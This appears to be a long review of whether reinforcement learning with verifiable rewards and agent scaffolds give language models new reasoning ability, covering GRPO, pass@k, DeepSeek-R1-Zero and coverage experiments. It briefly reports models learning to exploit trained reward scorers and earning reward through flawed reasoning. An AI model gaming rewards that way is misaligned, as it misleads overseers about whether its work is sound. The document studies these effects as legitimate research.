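# Whether reinforcement learning or agent scaffolds add genuine reasoning to language models

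## Base models, reinforcement learning, scaffolds and the meanings of "genuine reasoning"

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, a word or word fragment, comes next. It writes by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Such models now solve problems in mathematics, programming and planning that they could not solve a few years ago, and people credit much of this progress to reinforcement learning and scaffolds. Reinforcement learning is further training in which the model's own attempts are rewarded when they succeed. A scaffold is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and supplies it with tools, memory and checks.

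Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning and scaffolds give a model a new ability to reason or only bring out more often an ability it gained from its original training on text. The answer matters for predicting what later models will do. If the second view is right, the original training sets a limit that more reinforcement learning of the present kind will not raise.

### What each round of training does

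Developers first pre-train a model by running it over a very large body of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which is not yet an assistant. Given a competition problem, it may continue with a solution or with a second problem, because worksheets in its training text often list one problem after another. Because the choice of each token is random, the same prompt can produce nonsense on one attempt and a correct solution on another. One complete attempt, called a rollout, therefore reveals little about the model's other possible answers. Early reports described habits such as reflecting on a step or verifying it as products of reinforcement learning, but *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) takes up the possibility that the base model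 already had them.

Supervised fine-tuning usually follows pre-training. The model again learns to predict each token, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with good answers, which it learns to imitate. When a stronger model wrote the answers, this is called distillation. Those answers may contain methods that the model being trained would never have found by itself.

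Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without example solutions to imitate. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training step makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less probable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that in mathematics the program compares the final answer with a known one, while for code it runs unit tests, which are short checks that call the code and inspect the result. Because nobody has to label anything by hand, developers can run the procedure on a very large scale.

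The reward usually depends only on the outcome. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the training procedure therefore receives a single number at the end of a long text, with no indication of which steps deserved the credit. An attempt that reaches the right answer by accident earns as much as a sound derivation. Pan et al. also distinguish RLVR from the older reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer. That method works well for making a model helpful and harmless, but they consider it ill-suited to multi-step inference.

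Much of the dispute starts from the difference between distillation, which trains a model on another model's output, and RLVR, which trains it only on its own. If every attempt at a problem fails, RLVR has no successful answer to make more likely, so many suspect that it cannot add anything new. That suspicion is reasonable, but the argument does not prove it. Training takes many small steps, each of which shifts the distribution of answers, so a solution the model could not find at the start may become findable partway through.

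Strictly, a base model has had only pre-training, and some developers do apply RLVR to it directly. But many papers use "base model" for whatever model the reinforcement learning started from. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026), for example, compares several trained models with a shared "base" that is itself a product of distillation. Such a comparison can show what reinforcement learning adds to a distilled model, but not what it adds to pre-training.

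A reasoning model is trained, usually with RLVR, to write at length before it answers. The text it writes before the answer is called its chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces the idea to a 2022 prompting trick. Models gave better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems when users showed them some worked examples or just asked them to "think step by step". OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model trained to work this way without being prompted to. Each token the model writes joins the input from which it computes the next one, so it can use the text so far as scratch paper. But it may not use the words in that text the way a reader would.

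### What a scaffold does

A scaffold changes what goes into the model and what happens to its output, but not the model's weights. Some authors prefer the word "harness", as in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026).

Suppose a calendar program crashes on certain dates and its owner gives the bug to a coding agent, which here is a model in the simplest kind of scaffold. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a list of commands it may request: open a file, change a file, run the tests. The model writes a request to open the file that handles dates, and the scaffold opens it and adds its contents to the model's input. The model then writes a correction. The scaffold applies it, runs the tests and adds the result to the input. One test still fails, on 29 February, so the model writes a second correction. This loop of reading, acting and observing repeats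 until the tests pass or the scaffold reaches its limit on steps.

The model here only continued a text, while the scaffold carried out the commands, kept the record and decided when to stop. The model still has difficulty with the order of steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) argues that, for agents that call tools, making individual calls is easier than joining them into a workflow in which the output of one step determines the next.

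The unit tests in this example are a verifier, a procedure that judges whether an answer is correct. RLVR also needs a verifier, and could use the same tests. It uses the results to update the model's weights during training, so the model keeps whatever it gained after the tests are removed. A scaffold instead uses the results to filter and steer the output, and the benefit disappears when the scaffold is removed. So when a model working with a proof checker finds a proof, a claim that "it" reasoned should specify whether "it" means the model or the whole system, because the model may have failed on its own.

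### Four tests for "genuine"

Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. Most people would accept this description, but it combines several claims, and the debate about training adds the claims that the ability is new and that it is general. Each claim needs its own experiment. For example, someone can agree that a chess computer finds good moves when it beats the world champion by brute-force search, and still deny that it thinks about chess the way the champion does.

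The main test in the literature on RLVR is whether an addition lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before, even in many attempts. A score from single attempts mixes up what a model can do with how often it does it. In Yang's example, a model that solves a problem with probability 0.01 per attempt will usually fail on a single try, but has a 0.92 probability of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Researchers therefore sample the model many times with and without the addition and count the problems that each version solves at least once, a measure called pass@k for k attempts. A model's coverage is the set of problems it can solve in a feasible number of attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) uses a similar notion, "empirical support", for the correct solutions that a model can realistically find by sampling. If training makes correct answers more likely but leaves coverage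 unchanged, it has only sharpened the model.

The word "feasible" raises some difficulties. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so they use budgets such as 128 or 1,024. When the answer is a small whole number, a model may also guess it despite a worthless argument, and someone has to read the successful attempts to find out. If every attempt fails, a finite sample can't show whether a correct solution is impossible for the model or just very rare.

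Another kind of test keeps the model fixed and changes the problem, to see whether the ability survives new names, larger sizes and unfamiliar tasks. Part of the motive is contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data, which lets a model score by recall. Writing new problems rules out exact copies, but the new problems may still closely resemble ones in the training data. The usual remedy is obfuscation, which replaces the meaningful names in a problem with random strings and keeps its logic. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) contains a milder version for Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks, that uses ordinary but misleading words instead. "Pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The change doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which works on the logical structure, but it should trip up a model that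 has merely absorbed a lot of text about blocks. A model that passes may still have recognised the puzzle from its structure, since a grid on which something pushes boxes around resembles the game Sokoban whatever its parts are called.

Another question is whether the intermediate steps cause the answer. A model that writes a correct chain of thought and then a correct answer might have reached the answer by some other computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that such written rationales can mislead. Researchers can test whether the steps cause the answer by deleting them, corrupting them or substituting irrelevant ones, and seeing whether the answer changes. Outsiders can't fully run this test on the leading commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their raw chains of thought.

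The last test is whether the system can produce results absent from its training data, such as a proof of a previously unproved statement. Passing it rules out the simplest form of recall, and it is the easiest of the four tests for a layman to understand. It is also the least precise, because a new proof may consist entirely of known lemmas, and how much recombination counts as novelty is partly a matter of taste.

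A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A hypothetical model might solve Blocksworld tasks with twenty blocks only a few times in a thousand attempts. After RLVR, it solves them nearly every time by moving all the blocks to the table and building the required stacks from the bottom up. It does the same with a hundred blocks, and when every name is replaced by a random string. However, RLVR has not widened the model's coverage of the twenty-block tasks, since the model could already solve them before RLVR given enough tries. Nor has the model discovered anything, because the method is well known. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model's reasoning is genuine. It is if "genuine" means a general procedure that works reliably, but this has not been shown if the word means an ability that training created.

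### The main positions

Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR only raises the odds of correct solutions that the base model could already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. They confine this claim to current methods and expect better results from longer training or from training in interactive environments. They think distillation, by contrast, can introduce new patterns of reasoning.

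Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can build new skills by combining old ones, a process called composition. A model that can perform two operations separately may learn through RLVR to chain them. They consider this chaining a new skill, acquired much as people acquire theirs.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning adds genuine reasoning depends on whether the base model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each component step. Depending on the answers, reinforcement learning may amplify solutions the model already produces, compose steps it can already carry out, or achieve nothing. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) takes a similar position, and its title states the condition for learning.

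Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning at Arizona State University, thinks language models generate plausible candidates that something else has to check. He told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work partly because conventional software around them often guides and verifies their output. He calls what happens inside the model "approximate retrieval", closer to pattern matching than to reasoning.

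Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) conclude in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that the strongest models can now plan, though a series of earlier studies found that language models could not. The models they tested had no tools, so the claim is about the models themselves, not a scaffold.

Yue and Yuan disagree, at least about whether RLVR can ever widen coverage, and Qu tries to show that each is right about a different kind of starting point. Kambhampati and Corrêa disagree less than they seem to. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with an external validator and discarded the invalid ones, which is the sort of checking Kambhampati asks for. A model might also write valid plans by a process that Kambhampati would still not call reasoning. He disagrees more sharply with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who told the magazine that "the model is reasoning like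 a human would". Bubeck's claim is about the intermediate steps, so correct answers alone can't settle it.

Researchers disagree about how settled the question is. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) says the field has largely accepted sharpening as the explanation. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) list what reinforcement learning does to a model among the basic open questions. The second description looks more accurate, since Yuan and Qu both dispute the supposed consensus. By July 2026, after an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, nobody in Quanta Magazine's account denied that reasoning models produce correct and significant results, but they disagreed about how the models do so. That dispute is hard to settle from outside the companies because their models' inner workings are trade secrets.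 Yue's mathematics experiments use open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Qu's use models of under two billion, and every researcher the magazine interviewed acknowledged that failures found in smaller open models may not carry over to the newest products.

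## What a reinforcement-learning update changes in a language model

Let r(x, y) be the verifier's reward for an answer y to a problem x: 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. RLVR aims to maximise the expected reward:

J = E[r(x, y)]

Here E is the average over the training problems and over all the answers the model might write to them. Because the reward is always 0 or 1, J is the chance that a single attempt at a training problem succeeds. The objective has no term for new methods, sound steps or wider coverage, so any of these would be a side effect of getting more answers right.

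### One training step

Many developers pursue this objective with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict from a half-written answer how good the finished answer will be. GRPO replaces the second model's predictions with a comparison of several attempts at the same problem.

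Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and the verifier marks 2 of them correct. GRPO gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Rarer outcomes within a group have advantages of larger magnitude. A single success among 16 attempts has an advantage of +3.87, but when 15 of the 16 succeed, each success has only +0.26.

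The training program then adjusts the model's weights. Tokens from attempts with a positive advantage become more probable in the contexts where they occurred, and tokens from the other attempts become less probable. *DeepSeekMath*'s basic version gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if the model makes a mistake and later corrects it in a successful attempt, the update reinforces both the mistake and the correction. This effect partly evens out over many groups, because useful tokens appear more often in successes than in failures.

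GRPO also limits how far one update can go. It divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and gives no further credit once this ratio passes a bound. With a bound of 20%, a token from a successful attempt earns credit for rising from 0.50 to 0.60, but one that starts at 0.01 earns credit only up to 0.012. The bound therefore limits unlikely tokens to the smallest increases in probability, and some of those tokens may begin an unusual but correct solution. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to use tools on mathematics problems, raises the upper bound for this reason.

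A language model uses the same weights to produce all its text, so an update on one problem also changes the probabilities of answers to other problems, including answers the model has never sampled. The model could therefore have learned more than the solutions that earned rewards.

### When every attempt fails

If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the group mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, so *AgentMath* adds a small constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt.

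How often this happens depends on how hard the problem is for the model. If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one success. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, about 0.16% do.

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with 16 attempts per problem and went through the set of problems only 1.6 times. If the model's chance of solving a problem stayed at 1 in 10,000 per attempt, that problem would almost certainly never have earned a reward. If R1-Zero got better at such problems, the improvement must have come from training on other problems. Researchers have ways to get around this lack of reward, such as starting with easier tasks.

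### What the sharpening argument proves

The claim that RLVR only sharpens a model has some mathematics behind it. Many versions of the training subtract a penalty when the model moves away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. If p(y) is the reference model's probability of writing answer y to a given problem and q(y) is the trained model's, training maximises

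E[r(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far q has moved from p, and β sets the price of moving. To find the best q, set the derivative for each answer to zero while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. This makes r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) the same for every answer, and therefore

q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

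Since r is either 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), and then rescales all the probabilities. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by algebra nine times as often as by drawing a diagram. The ideal trained model keeps that nine-to-one ratio. This is pure sharpening, which moves probability from wrong answers to right ones without adding a method or changing the relative frequencies of the methods that work.

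With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,026. If the reference model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the correct answers have a weight of 0.0001 × 22,026 ≈ 2.20 and the wrong ones a weight of 0.9999, so the new chance of success is 2.20/3.20, or about 69%. A starting chance of 1 in 100 rises to 99.6%, while 1 in a million rises to only 2.2%.

So "the base model could already do it" can describe both trivial and enormous changes. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 60% to 90%, its user occasionally avoids a second try. If the rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 69%, the model needs about one and a half attempts on average instead of 10,000. Without a verifier, the earlier model would have been useless on that problem, because nobody could have picked out the one good answer. Both changes are sharpening by definition, but the second is in practice a new ability.

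The formula also implies that an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. In theory this rules out no text, because a language model computes its token probabilities with a function called a softmax, which never returns exactly zero. In practice, training is limited by the answers it samples. The formula describes the best possible end point, but GRPO moves towards it only through the successes it samples, and if only 1 in 10,000 attempts succeeds, it may never sample one. Larger groups, longer runs and better transfer from easier problems can all loosen this constraint, so it isn't a fixed property of the base model.

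The formula fits actual training runs only loosely. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts, and the penalty is often very weak. *DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04, which raises the factor to about 72 billion, enough to lift a chance of one in a billion to 98.6%. *DeepSeek-R1* sets it to 0.001, which in the formula is almost no restraint. During R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so for most of the run the penalty didn't tie the trained model to the base model.

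Many runs drop the penalty. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* leave it out to encourage exploration, and Yue and colleagues removed it when they compared training algorithms. Without it, all models that always answer correctly score equally well on the objective, however strange their methods, so the formula no longer predicts which of them training will reach. Sharpening is still a reasonable guess, because training starts from the base model and reinforces that model's own successes, but the mathematics no longer guarantees it, so it has to be tested by experiment.

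DeepSeek had already found evidence for that guess in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO. It compares a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. After training, the most common of several answers was correct more often, but pass@k did not rise. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning seemed to have made correct answers more likely without improving the model's fundamental capabilities. They thought this might be partly because they had used a simple sampling method and only questions from the earlier supervised fine-tuning. Because the model had already been fine-tuned, the result doesn't directly concern a base model.

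### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

A year later, DeepSeek reported results that many people took as evidence of more than sharpening. It made R1-Zero by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning first. The prompt told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the required format, regardless of how the model reasoned. DeepSeek did not use a trained model to score the reasoning tasks because it had seen language models learn to exploit such scorers.

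On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025), an outside researcher said the resulting R1 model had been "quite influential" among AI researchers.

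Recall is unlikely to explain all of this. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten tokens with the test problems, though it acknowledges that this filter can't catch paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, which took place after the base model's training data ended. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built on the same base, scored 43.2%.

R1-Zero's answers also grew longer over the run, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. This was probably because longer attempts succeeded more often, since they left room to check a step or try another approach. Both accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the improvement depended on the higher limit.

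But the training formula itself can also lengthen answers. *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by that attempt's length. Each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong answer of 200, which favours long wrong answers over short ones. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the formula without this division, so it is unclear whether R1-Zero was affected. *Reasoning Curriculum* instead divides by the group's total length, which gives every token in the group equal weight.

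The paper's most famous example is a half-trained R1-Zero's solution to an equation with nested square roots. After squaring both sides and rearranging, the model wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had developed a new way of reasoning by itself. The researchers also counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. But longer answers contain more words of every kind, so these counts don't show how much of the increase came from a greater tendency to reflect.

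Other researchers soon found reflection in models that had no reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues cite several 2025 studies which suggest that reflection in RLVR models comes from their base models. They also read correct solutions from among 2,048 samples that a base model generated for the hardest AIME problems, and found that these tended to be long and to include reflection. These findings weaken the claim that reflection originates in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may still matter a great deal, since a behaviour that appears in a few answers out of thousands is of little use until training makes it common. In later experiments, some models improved even with random rewards, which made it harder still to tell what models learn from the rewards.

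DeepSeek's own account supports both sides. The main text describes reasoning strategies that the model developed on its own. According to an appendix, the base model had seen a large amount of mathematics and code, and web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. The appendix gives an explanation close to the sharpening view: this exposure let the model produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve the good ones.

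The AIME scores are averages over problems, so they are consistent with each of these accounts. A starting score of 15.6% could mean that the base model solved every problem about one time in six. In that case R1-Zero only became more reliable, and the change is small by the formula above. Or the base model might have solved a few problems every time and the rest never, in which case reinforcement learning made new problems solvable. Measuring the base model's pass@k can distinguish these cases.

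## Comparing the base and trained model over many attempts

R1-Zero's AIME scores don't show whether it learned to solve new problems or only became more reliable on those it could already solve. Several groups have tried to find out for smaller models by comparing pass@k before and after training.

### Pass@k and crossing curves

If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, so researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

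pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 252 groups of five, and 56 contain no correct attempt. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula would give 67%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. A benchmark's score is the mean over its problems.

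Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After RLVR, it solves six of them in 80% of attempts and the other four never. Pass@1 has risen from 5% to 48%. With more attempts, the trained model's score soon levels off at 60% because it never solves the other four problems. The base model's score keeps rising, overtakes the trained model's at about 18 attempts, and is nearly 100% at 128. The trained model is better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

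### Where base models overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues found this crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each with a version that other researchers had trained by RLVR, mostly with GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's school word problems to AIME 2024. Both models in each pair received the same prompt with no worked examples and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

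The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with especially strong AIME results, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually lost the lead.

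The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 consecutive problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. The starting models for programming and visual reasoning had already undergone instruction tuning or distillation, so they were not strictly base models.

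Yue et al. attribute the pattern to the enormous number of possible texts. A program can learn Go from random play, but random text almost never solves a mathematics problem, so RLVR has to start from what pre-training made likely. Attempts that stray far from this usually turn into nonsense and get no reward, so training keeps strengthening the familiar approaches. Less varied output explains only part of the trained model's shortfall. Yue et al. raised its sampling temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

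### Whether the base model was guessing

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model's pass@k could therefore rise at large k without any sound reasoning.

To check whether the models were guessing, Yue et al. read the successful attempts on the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Each model had 25 such problems on GSM8K. The base model wrote at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without writing any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The base model wrote a correct chain for five of six rarely solved problems, with one unclear case left out, and the trained model for four of six. These checks make pure guessing an unlikely explanation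 for the whole pattern, though on AIME they cover only a handful of problems.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, using up to 1,024 attempts. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain several times, and the researchers manually checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems.

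Wen et al. saw the base model catch up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue et al. had. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model kept a clear lead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. But the two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, where the base model found correct solutions within a few tries, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen et al. attribute the Minerva result to a mismatch with the training data, since DAPO trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers and Minerva has many physics problems with free-form answers.

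Wen et al. also explain why rewarding only the answer could improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound chain of thought ends in the right answer and β the chance that a flawed one does. If α is greater than β, sound chains have a positive advantage on average and flawed ones a negative one. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1. In a large GRPO group, a sound chain then has an average advantage of about +1.46 and a flawed one about −0.36. This is a good reason to expect sounder reasoning after RLVR, but it is consistent with sharpening, because the model must already produce some sound chains before training. The improvement is also slow. In their DAPO run, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, while a substantial fraction of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

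Yue et al. and Wen et al. disagree about how often base models reach hard AIME answers through sound reasoning, and neither has enough evidence to settle it. Yue et al. used human readers but checked very few problems. Wen et al. judged far more attempts, but with a fallible model that may prefer the long, explicit style of a trained reasoner to a base model's terser work. Guessing also can't easily explain the programming results, because a program rarely passes all its unit tests by luck. But the programming evidence is mixed too. Wen et al. cite a 2025 paper on another model, AceReason-Nemotron, which reported a lasting gain from RLVR on a newer version of LiveCodeBench.

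### Whether the trained model's solutions were already there

Yue et al. make a stronger claim than that base models cover more problems. They say that the reasoning paths of the trained models already exist in the base models, and their main evidence is a test of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token))

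where the sum runs over all the tokens and P is the probability the model gave to each. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty.

The researchers picked two AIME problems at random and collected 16 answers to each from the 7-billion-parameter base model and 16 from its trained version. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers matched the lower part of the range for its own answers, which means the trained model's answers were fairly typical of the base model's output.

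Two problems are very few for a claim about all reasoning paths. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide a single decisive step. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on one unusual choice, such as introducing a new variable, and the base model gives that token a probability of 1 in 10,000. This raises the perplexity of the whole solution by less than 1% compared with a token whose probability is close to 1. The solution would look typical, yet the base model would almost never write it. The perplexity test therefore supports the view that RLVR doesn't change a model's general style of reasoning, but it can't rule out that RLVR adds a few new and important decisions.

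### Whether more training widens or narrows coverage

Yue et al. also ran RLVR themselves on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and measured the model during training. They kept another 821 problems for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
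| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

From step 150 to step 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but on the test problems it rose by only about 3 points. Pass@256 fell on both sets. The later training therefore mostly taught the model to solve its training problems more reliably, while reducing the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts.

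The early fall is small, however, and it depends on the algorithm. Yue et al. trained the same base model with six algorithms, and three of the trained models matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six did. These differences are too small to show that coverage grew, but they suggest that a moderate amount of RLVR leaves it roughly unchanged.

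In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one domain, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model could explore enough. Liu's team reported new reasoning patterns after longer training, but also acknowledged a loss of coverage, measured by pass@k. The table above shows that longer training on a single kind of problem can make coverage worse, so if *ProRL* is right, the variety of problems probably matters as much as the number of steps.

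A falling total can also hide gains on individual problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems and tracked its results on 976 others. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 711 and failed on 265. After 20 passes through the training problems, the model could solve 38 of the 265 but could no longer solve 152 of the 711.

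Some of these changes are chance. Going from no successes in 256 attempts to one is weak evidence that a model has changed, because an unchanged model could easily produce the same result. Chen et al. calculate that chance is an unlikely explanation only once there are about five successes. Only 3 of the 38 gained problems reached that number after training, while 32 of the 152 lost ones had reached it before, so the evidence for the losses is much stronger than the evidence for the gains.

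Chen et al. blame the losses on what they call overtraining. RLVR typically makes 8 attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's success rate is probably around 1 in 8, and at that rate its pass@256 is already nearly 100%. More training on the problem can't extend coverage, but it keeps making the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on two of the benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

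Chen et al. tested this explanation by training only on problems where all 8 attempts had failed. GRPO provides no training signal on such problems, but they used a reward of −1 for each wrong answer, so training could still make the sampled mistakes less likely. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. They also built a gentler method that gives most weight to rarely solved problems. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3% (three problems out of 30), but the gains on three larger benchmarks were at most 0.4 points. So RLVR doesn't have to narrow coverage, and stopping training earlier avoids much of the loss even without these methods. The evidence that RLVR can widen coverage is weaker, since it comes from one training run per method on one set of problems.

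Distillation widened coverage much more clearly than RLVR did. Yue et al. compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an RLVR-trained version and with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The distilled model stayed well above the base model at every k.

This makes the results of curriculum training, which orders problems by difficulty, hard to interpret. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first sampled a model 256 times on each training problem to find the ones it could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to a few of these, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The original models had failed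 on 538 problems between them. After training, they could solve 226 of these but failed on 38 others they had solved before, whereas Chen et al. found more losses than gains.

Each cycle used 20 to 43 of the stronger model's solutions, far fewer than ordinary distillation uses. But Cai et al. do not separate the effect of these solutions from that of the reinforcement learning, so the gains may support Yue's view of distillation as much as they contradict his view of RLVR.

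Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that Wen et al. used as a judge, scored 0% on AIME 2024 in single attempts and 15.2% on MATH500. A tight limit on answer length or a strict format rule could produce such scores. If so, the model may have "newly solved" some problems only by learning to present its answers properly. Chen et al. found a similar effect in their own tests. The base model's scores rose on every benchmark when they accepted any correct answer it had marked as final, anywhere in the text.

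### Sharpening a model without training it

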